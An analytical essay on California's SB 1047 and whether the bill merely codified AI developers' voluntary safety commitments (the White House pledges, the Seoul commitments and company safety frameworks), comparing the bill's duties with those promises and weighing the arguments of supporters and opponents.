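# The "we already do this" argument over writing AI developers' safety practices into law

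## SB 1047 and the safety promises that came before it

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and take precautions against those risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The best-known frontier developers had already publicly promised to do this kind of testing. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, emphasized this in his office's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, calling the bill a measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made."

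To codify a practice or a promise is to turn it into a legal duty. Wiener's description implies the codification argument, which holds that a developer that already does something has little ground to oppose a law requiring it. Opponents could use the same fact to make the redundancy argument, which holds that a law is unnecessary if developers already do what it would require. Both arguments depend on what the companies had promised by 2024 and what the bill would have required of them.

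### The White House commitments

The first set of promises dates from 21 July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), named the signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). These were public promises about safety practice, and no law required the companies to make or keep them.

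The companies made eight promises, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most relevant here was to red-team every major new release, which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to use outside experts as well as their own staff, and to look in particular at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to control physical systems or copy itself. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to publish reports on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. The remaining promises covered information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and the use of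 AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. Companies promised to report on anything alarming they found when testing a new model, but not to hold the model back. There was also no penalty for breaking the commitments. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described them as "not enforceable." The closest thing to a sanction was general consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public.

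In the document, the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House described the promises as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies had therefore signed a text in which regulation was the expected next stage, but they had not agreed to any particular regulation, let alone one from a state legislature.

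### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Two months later, in September, Anthropic (2023) made a stronger kind of promise by adopting the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if the tests go badly. The research group METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023.

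Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company placed its models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to act and replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to have enough security before training such a model that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal it, and to have experts red-team it intensively before release. If the company's models improved faster than its precautions, it would pause training or delay release. In its announcement, Anthropic itself contrasted its commitment not to release a dangerous model with the White House text,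 "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming."

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under it, the company would score each model, before and after adding safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. Only a model scoring medium or below after safeguards could be released to the public, and only one scoring high or below could be developed further. For example, a model would score high in the second area if it enabled someone with an introductory course in biology to create a threat, and OpenAI could not release it unless safeguards lowered that score.

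Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came third. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented its policy on 17 May 2024. The policy set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with corresponding security and deployment measures (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Four days after that, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies each agreed to publish such a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven original White House signers among them, with Google signing together with DeepMind. Newcomers included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit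 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also reaffirmed the White House practices, almost item by item.

The Seoul text has no penalty clause either. Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly, and they could withhold sensitive commercial details. The companies' own frameworks made the strongest promises, but they were also the easiest to revise, because the company that wrote each one could rewrite it. Anthropic required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI described its framework as a "living document." The companies had a good reason to leave room for revision,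 because nobody knew in 2023 how to measure these risks well, and Anthropic admitted that it had not yet written the rules for level 4.

The frameworks also differed in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, while nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

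Some people who welcomed the Seoul commitments already had legislation in mind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said in the UK government announcement that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, speaking as an adviser to xAI in the same announcement, said they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation." Hendrycks also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was by then backing California's SB 1047.

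### What SB 1047 would have required

That political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of the bill's three sponsors, along with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it. Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, was the bill's author.

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to a company that adapted someone else's covered model, if it spent over $10 million and used about a third as much computing power doing so. These thresholds were high for 2024. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024)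 described the models in question as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be a crime for a person; or something of comparable gravity.

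SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing for catastrophic risk and limiting it. The protocol was in effect a safety framework with legal force, and the developer would have had to publish it with sensitive parts blacked out. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year, send the state an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would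 have prohibited retaliation against employees who took concerns to the authorities.

The state Attorney General would enforce the bill and could take developers to court. The bill also set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, including yearly updates to the computing threshold, but the board had no power to license models. Two other provisions, which matter less to this argument, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were and the state to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

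### From introduction to passage

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it changed a great deal before it reached the governor. The table compares the March version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), with the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 18 June and the version that passed.

| | March | June | August (passed) |
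|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same, with a $10 million floor for adapted models |
| What the developer had to do | Certify under penalty of perjury that it could exclude hazardous capabilities, or else adopt safeguards | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Take reasonable care to avoid that risk |
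| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no Division |
| Outside audits | Audits "as appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |

Most of these changes favored the industry. Reasonable care, the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances, is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and courts have long experience with it. The August amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). The exception was the audits, which the final version brought forward by two years.

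The Senate first approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 49 to 15, so the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The bill lost support in the Senate over a summer in which Wiener had mostly been softening it.

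### Who stood where

The first organised opposition came from business associations, and by June the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill. OpenAI opposed it in a letter on 21 August, arguing, as Brice reported, that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Meta and Google sent lawmakers their own objections. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, campaigned against the bill, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator organised founders to do the same. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed," and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt smaller developers most.

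The codification argument does not apply to all of these opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so it was fair to ask why they did not want the law to require what they had already promised. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Li had signed neither, so they could oppose the bill without inconsistency, and any answer to them had to rest on the bill's merits.

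In July, Anthropic's position was "support if amended." Among other things, it objected to pre-harm enforcement, which meant the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking a rule before any damage had occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its harms. Brice noted that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements, and Amodei stressed that some such framework was needed, whether or not it was SB 1047.

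The bill's supporters included its three sponsors, other groups concerned with AI safety, some startups, and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google, wanted "legislation with real teeth." In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, so it is a little misleading to speak of what "the labs" wanted.

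### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security," Newsom (2024) wrote, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. As a result, he argued, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where the technology was heading.

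The bill's text supports some of these criticisms better than others. It let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, which partly met his demand for adaptability. But he was right that a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill, because only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. His remark about basic functions is less convincing. A developer's duties applied to the whole model, whatever customers used it for, but they concerned only harms on the scale of mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars.

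Newsom took up the companies' general objection that the bill might hold back innovation. He also preferred to look at how a system is deployed, which is close to the argument from Andreessen Horowitz and others that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models. He rejected OpenAI's claim that the federal government should handle the matter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He wrote nothing about liability or vague wording, two of the industry's main complaints. Taken at face value, his objection to the size threshold supports a law that would cover more companies, including some of the small ones Li was worried about.

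Newsom did not support the redundancy argument either. He told legislators that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, that "safety protocols must be adopted," and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. At the time, the leading developers had written their own protocols and faced no such consequences for violating them.

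## The argument, premise by premise, and its use by both sides

Wiener tied the bill to the developers' own promises from the start. In the February press release announcing it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his office noted that several large developers in California had made voluntary commitments, and described the bill's precautions as in line with the industry's best practices. In May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the testing that companies already did "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047." He made the argument most fully in three texts that summer, each for a different audience.

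On 1 July, Wiener wrote to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), said that the large labs had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing." He argued that the bill would legally require the testing, whereas voluntary commitments "may shift and change" as companies get new leaders and new competitors. He also used the labs' commitments to dispute the prediction that companies would leave California, arguing that they had little reason to move to avoid tests they had already promised to run. Neither investment firm had made such a promise itself, so he was arguing only that the bill would do little harm.

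On 11 August, Wiener wrote to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California who opposed the bill and had complained that the safety standards it referred to did not yet exist. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he pointed to the Seoul commitments and draft guidance from the federal standards agency NIST as evidence that the standards were taking shape. He therefore used the developers' promises both to show that they had accepted the idea of testing and to suggest that someone could write down what the testing should involve. He added that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments."

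Only the third text, published on 21 August, was a reply to a company that had made the promises. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener observed that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill in its letter. He took this to mean that OpenAI accepted the core duties as "reasonable and implementable," and concluded that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing."

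Wiener was right that OpenAI had not argued that it was unreasonable to require safety testing or the ability to shut a model down. But he read a good deal into that silence. OpenAI had objected to California's Attorney General and a state board overseeing matters of national security, and a company that thinks the wrong government is acting has no need to address each clause of a bill.

### The four premises

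Put in order, the codification argument runs as follows:

1. The developers say that they test their models for catastrophic risk and limit that risk.
2. The bill requires them to do this.
3. A duty to do what one already does costs little.
4. So if a developer opposes the bill, its practice is probably weaker than it claims, or it wants to stay free to drop the practice.

Wiener's three texts contain the first three steps. The fourth is an inference that other supporters drew, and it is much the most contentious.

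The first premise can mean that companies already run safety tests or only that they have promised to. In May Wiener wrote about testing that companies were already conducting, but in July and August he wrote mostly about testing they had committed to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more careful in June, describing the bill's risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement." The difference affects the third premise. A requirement to run tests adds little to the costs of a company that already runs them, but for a company that has only promised to, it could cost as much as the tests themselves. Supporters would then need to argue that the company should bear the cost because it gave its word.

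Whether the second premise is true depends on how much detail one includes. "Test large models for catastrophic risk" describes both the promises and the bill, but the bill also contained yearly audits, signed statements and penalties. In its July letter on the bill, Anthropic called the required safety and security protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted. Protocols that are similar in spirit could still differ in expensive ways, and only comparing the texts can show how large the differences were.

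As for the third premise, the same act can cost more once a law requires it. The company has to document the act, pay someone to check that the documents satisfy the law, and accept a penalty if a court disagrees. It also gives up some freedom to change the practice later. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, complained about this kind of cost, asking whether startups should be spending their money on lawyers, auditors and consultants. His point also applies to large companies, though startups were a poor example, since few would ever spend $100 million on training a model.

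After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours." This is stronger evidence than Wiener's assurances, because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill itself. But the legislature had by then adopted many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and a developer with a less complete framework might have found the same bill more burdensome.

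### Harmless, necessary, or insincere

Supporters concluded from these premises that the bill would do developers no harm, that California needed it, and that developers who opposed it were insincere. They often didn't distinguish between these conclusions, though any one could be true while the others were false.

If developers really do the testing, it follows from the first three premises that the bill was harmless. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized the supporters' view as "merely formalizing voluntary commitments," where "merely" implies harmlessness. The Assembly committee made the same claim when it called the bill's requirements "not onerous," partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

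The same premises do not show that California needed the bill. The first premise counts against it, because if every developer tests its models properly and always will, a law requiring the tests changes nothing. Wiener therefore had to give separate reasons, and he gave two. One was that promises may not last. In his May letter, he predicted that as more money came into the industry, companies would feel growing pressure to move quickly, "potentially despite safety." A company could drop a practice the law did not require if it got a new chief executive or faced a fast-moving rival.

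Wiener's other reason was that some companies had promised nothing. He wanted "all developers" to take the basic steps that many were already taking, and a law would apply to any company that trained a large enough model and did business in California. Anthropic gave him some support on this point in August 2024, when it told Newsom that some companies still had no safety framework and that others had been vague about theirs.

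These reasons are hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill was harmless. To do any good, SB 1047 would have had to burden some developer by making it run a test or delay a release against its wishes. The bill could do good and still be harmless to a given developer only if the burden fell on other companies, or on that developer at another time. It would have required little of a conscientious developer in 2025, but more of a careless rival, and more of the conscientious developer too if it later became careless. This is a coherent case for a law, and probably the one Wiener had in mind, but it means that the bill could be nearly harmless only to developers that kept their promises.

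The claim that opponents were insincere requires the stronger assumption that a developer with a sound safety practice would have no good reason to oppose the bill. Wiener did not accuse opponents of insincerity in his three summer texts. He called OpenAI's warning about companies leaving the state a "tired argument," but he did not write that OpenAI planned to break its promises.

### The redundancy argument

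The bill's opponents also cited the developers' promises. Shortly before the Assembly vote, a coalition of business associations sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged them to vote no. The coalition argued for a national approach to AI and said this was why "many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on behalf of thirteen associations to ask for a veto. It again cited the commitments, alongside Newsom's and President Biden's 2023 executive orders on AI, as evidence that its members supported safe innovation.

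OpenAI (2024) similarly cited its own promises in its letter to Wiener opposing the bill. It said the federal commitments "reinforced our existing practices" and provided a framework to "standardize and formalize" safety work across the industry. (OpenAI described the commitments as part of Biden's executive order, but companies had made them three months before he issued it.) The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, told Newsom that the bill was premature and would "duplicate the federal efforts."

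None of them made the redundancy argument in its pure form, which is that developers already do what the bill requires, a law requiring what already happens achieves nothing, and every law imposes some burden, so legislators should reject the bill. The California coalition cited the promises mainly as a sign of good faith and as part of a federal approach that it preferred. The U.S. Chamber worried about duplicating the federal government's work rather than the companies'. Still, using the promises to oppose the bill depends on something like the redundancy argument, because they were a reason to vote no only if they already did at least part of what the bill would do.

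The coalition undercut the argument in its own letter by telling Newsom that it would support "doing something similar" to the federal measures in California, through an executive order or a bill the following year. If voluntary promises made a state law unnecessary in 2024, they would presumably make one unnecessary in 2025 too. The coalition objected mainly to what this particular bill contained, including "unrealistic guarantees," liability for what other people did with a model, and customer checks that it called "industry-killing."

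Those complaints contradict the second premise, that the bill required only what developers had promised, and so also contradict the redundancy argument, which depends on it. If the bill would have crippled the industry, it must have required much more than the industry was already doing. It is therefore hard to argue that the same provision is both redundant and ruinous.

### Why the same fact can support both sides

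Companies can comply cheaply with a law that stays close to what they already do, but such a law also changes little. Because existing practice lowers both the law's costs and its benefits, it can't establish by itself which is larger, and each side needs a further premise to support its conclusion.

Supporters have to add that the practice might lapse, that some companies lack it, or that outsiders cannot tell whether it is happening. They also have to show that a legal duty would help. Opponents have to add that the practice will continue without a law at every company where it matters, and that a legal duty would have drawbacks.

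The opponents' assumption about continuity is more demanding than it may appear. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five frontier developers, and that each has a 95 percent chance of keeping up proper testing in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it up is about 77 percent over one year and only about 28 percent over five. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a developer that cuts its testing and releases its models sooner puts pressure on the other four.

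Most lapses in testing would probably hurt nobody, and a law would not guarantee that companies complied. Its value depends on how much it would change their behavior. In the same invented example, a law that raised each company's yearly figure from 95 to 99 percent would raise the five-year figure from 28 to about 78 percent. A law that raised the yearly figure only to 96 percent would bring the five-year figure to about 36 percent, and opponents could reasonably ask whether that was worth the paperwork. Neither side in 2024 had the data to estimate such numbers, which helps explain why people who agreed about the promises could disagree so completely about the bill.

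OpenAI later offered a version of the redundancy argument that partly fills the gap. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed up to a parallel regulatory framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or had entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. The developer would then have made its promise to a public authority, which might hold it to that promise. How useful this would be depends on whether the authority can inspect the developer's work and act on a breach, powers that the 2023 White House commitments did not give the government.

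### A dutiful son and a restaurant

The inference from opposition to insincerity is easier to judge in an example that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a man visits his mother every week, and his government proposes a law requiring adults to visit their parents weekly. He opposes the law, although he truthfully says he already does what it requires, and complying would take almost no extra effort. Few people would conclude that he is planning to stop visiting her.

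He has several honest reasons to object. His mother values the visits partly because he chooses to make them, and if the law required them, she could no longer be sure that he did. An official would have to decide whether a phone call counts when he has the flu. The law would also protect little, because his mother would know at once if he stopped coming, and no one outside the family would be harmed. The argument for this law has the same form as the codification argument, and its first three premises are true, but its conclusion is false. So the form of the codification argument cannot be what makes it persuasive.

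Now suppose a restaurant owner says she keeps her fish cold but opposes a rule that would make her log the temperature of her refrigerators twice a day. Her customers have more reason to wonder about her, because they will fall ill if a refrigerator fails and they cannot see into the kitchen. The fish is also equally safe whether she keeps it cold by choice or because the law requires it.

She may still be honest. The log takes up her staff's time, and an inspector might fine her for a missing entry even on a day when the fish was cold. Since she already keeps the fish cold, the rule adds only the proof, which accounts for most of the burden on her and most of the value to her customers. Her customers can relax a little if she explains which entries are pointless and suggests a less burdensome kind of record, but they have grounds to worry if she only tells them to trust her.

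The two cases differ mainly in who gets hurt when the practice stops, and whether those people can find out in time. On both counts a frontier developer is closer to the restaurant. The victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid may never have used the model involved, and they can't check on its developer beforehand. Anthropic told Newsom that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans, or to learn the results of tests run under them. It added that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about either. A safety test is also as useful when the law requires it as when it is voluntary, which isn't true of a visit to one's mother.

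The restaurant comparison has another weakness. Restaurants have reliable thermometers, and food scientists broadly agree on how cold fish needs to be. AI developers in 2024 had nothing comparable. Anthropic described safety as a young field in which best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research." A restaurant owner who had to log readings from an unproven instrument, against a limit that nobody had properly established, would have a much better reason to complain, even if she kept her fish as cold as she knew how. Similarly, a developer might want to stay free to drop a test because it expects to find a better one. Wanting that freedom is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, contrary to the fourth premise.

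So the comparison supports outside checks on developers better than it supports the charge that they were insincere. Opposition to a bill is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that insincere developers are more likely to oppose it than sincere ones. In 2024 a sincere developer could have worried about liability, vague wording, cost, or different rules in each state. Anthropic had written the first safety framework and still declined to support the July version of the bill.

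But a sincere developer also had a reason to want the law. It was already paying for safety tests that some of its rivals might be skipping, and the law would make them pay too. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the bill when it wrote that the industry as a whole needed incentives to take safety seriously. A sincere developer could still have opposed the bill if it thought the drawbacks outweighed this advantage, but it is fair to ask which drawbacks it means.

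### The former employees' letter

On 22 August, the day after OpenAI came out against the bill, two of its former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They argued that OpenAI and other developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in the White House and Seoul commitments. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and would hold them accountable if they were not. They concluded, as Wiener had not, that OpenAI's opposition raised "questions about the strength of those commitments," and wrote that its complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

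Saunders and Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI had released GPT-4 prematurely in India, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach. They said the company had made departing employees sign away their right to criticize it, under threat of losing equity worth millions of dollars.

These allegations support their case better than the inference from opposition does. If OpenAI broke its own safety procedures, its practice was weaker than it claimed, whatever its position on SB 1047. But the White House commitments did not cover GPT-4, so the episode in India would have breached an internal rule rather than the public promises Wiener was citing. It is still a reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep those promises.

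Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had named its objections and asked for amendments. A company's response to an offer to change a bill is a better test of its sincerity than whether it opposes the bill. The restaurant owner does well to say which entries are pointless for the same reason. OpenAI looks worse by this test because its public letter proposed no changes to the bill's duties. But OpenAI also thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, and it may have asked for changes in those discussions that it didn't make public.

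## Whether the bill asked for what the companies had promised

The second premise of the codification argument is that SB 1047 required what developers already said they did. Comparing the texts can test this. The table lists ten duties from the bill as the California Legislature passed it, each beside the closest promise in the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or a safety framework in force in 2024. In the last column, a duty counts as promised if a company that kept its promise would already be doing roughly the same thing, regardless of how firm the promise was or who would check compliance.

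| Duty in the bill | Nearest promise | Who published it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for its ability to cause critical harm before releasing it | Assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" | UK government (Seoul) | Promised |
| Put appropriate safeguards in place | Explain how safeguards will "keep risks within defined thresholds" | UK government (Seoul) | Promised |
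| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | UK government (Seoul) | Promised |
| Publish a safety and security protocol | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | UK government (Seoul) | Promised |
| Secure the model against theft and misuse | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | White House | Promised |
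| Be able to shut the model down promptly | For more dangerous models, be able to "restrict access in the case of an extreme safety emergency" | Anthropic | Partly promised |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Have test results "audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | OpenAI | Partly promised |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | White House | Partly promised |
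| Let employees take concerns to the authorities without retaliation | Have an internal complaints policy that would "allow for anonymous feedback" | Anthropic | New |
| Cloud providers must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | None | None | New |

The five duties that companies had promised were the safety work itself: testing, safeguards, holding back a dangerous model, a written plan and security. Most of the bill's other duties would have helped outsiders check whether a company was doing that work.

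Some of these verdicts are debatable. OpenAI promised outside audits of its test results, but its own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often they happened. Under the bill, an auditor would have checked every year that the developer was complying with all its main safety duties. The Seoul text required companies only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders were involved in assessing their models. When the White House commitments appeared, Fortune (2023) pointed out that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

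Anthropic had also promised to exchange information about incidents with other AI companies once it had a level 3 model. No company had promised to report incidents to a state government or to meet a deadline for reporting them. Anthropic planned a way for employees to complain inside the company, but the bill would have protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even to report a dangerous model whose developer had broken no law.

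The shutdown duty covered only copies of a model under the developer's control. As the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains, a company that had published its model's weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. This mattered to Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models.

The table also makes Wiener's case look slightly stronger than it was when he introduced the bill in February 2024, because four of its five "promised" rows rely on the Seoul commitments, which companies made three months later, in May. In February only Anthropic and OpenAI had published rules for holding back a dangerous model. The industry's promises came to match the bill more closely while the legislature was debating it.

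### Smaller disasters

The bill and the frameworks also defined disaster differently. Anthropic's framework covered events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's used a similar figure for economic damage, or severe harm to many people. The bill's threshold for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was $500 million in damage, several hundred times lower. A developer could therefore have run every test in its framework, found no risk of catastrophe by its own definition, and still had work to do under the bill.

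In practice the gap was probably smaller than it looks from these figures, because the companies tested what a model could do rather than how much damage it would cause. OpenAI would have scored a model high in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A model with that ability might cause $500 million of damage or $500 billion. But a company that had relied on its own definition of catastrophe would have had to check whether its tests also detected models capable of the smaller disasters.

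### Similar words, different duties

Even where a promise and a law cover the same acts, they can bind a company to different degrees, partly because the promthe promises use weaker verbs. In the Seoul text, companies set out the processes "they intend to follow" if a model becomes too dangerous. The White House signers promised to "invest in" security and "work toward" sharing information, and a company can do both without achieving much security or sharing much information. Read literally, even the Seoul promise on safeguards is only to "articulate" how the safeguards will work.

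Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the most tentative of the three published in time for the debate. The company was "aiming to" test its models each time a measure of their training effort grew sixfold. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" its release or further development, or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. Anthropic's wording, "we commit to pause," was much firmer.

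The bill used "shall" throughout, but the duties it imposed were often modest. A developer had to "consider" official guidance, for example, but did not have to follow it. Many other duties were to take reasonable care, which is less demanding than a duty to succeed. The bill was therefore firmer than the companies' promises in requiring developers to act, but it was often no more specific about what they had to do.

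A second difference is who judges whether the company has done enough. The Seoul companies would continue with a risky model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below their thresholds, so each company judges itself. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated made the final decision, with or without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could overrule that decision. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report to its board each quarter on how well the company was following its policy.

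Under the bill, the developer would still have written the protocol, chosen the tests and decided whether to release the model. But the Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol and the full audit report, and a court could have made the final judgment. The court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

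OpenAI's safety team already had to write a monthly report for the company's leadership and board, and Anthropic's officer had to write a quarterly one. A company that wrote such reports would have had much of what it needed for the bill's annual statement of compliance. The new requirements were that a senior officer sign the statement and that it go to a public official.

Finally, a company can rewrite its own promise, as the Seoul text and the frameworks all allowed. Google DeepMind expected its framework to "evolve substantially." Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development making a global catastrophe imminent. Companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is version 3.1.

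The bill left developers more room to change their safety protocols than its critics tended to admit. A developer could have changed its protocol at any time, as long as it published the new version within 30 days and kept a record of the old ones, and it would have had to review the protocol every year. But it could not have changed the duty of reasonable care or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas a company with a voluntary framework can change its own release rule if it finds the rule inconvenient.

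### Anthropic's "safety core"

On 23 July 2024, while the bill could still be amended, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that the bill had a "safety core" worth keeping. This core was that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be open and honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic had by then applied its own framework to two major product launches, and called the framework a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

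Anthropic placed three kinds of provision outside the core. The first was broad enforcement of standards for the plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about what works in such a young field. It said its leaders had spent months refining its own policy, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. The second was new state bodies and powers, chiefly the Frontier Model Division, which would have set standards without having built a frontier model. The third was provisions that did little to prevent a catastrophe, including rules on the pricing of computing power, parts of the whistleblower section, and a requirement that cloud providers check their customers, which Anthropic believed duplicated federal requirements.

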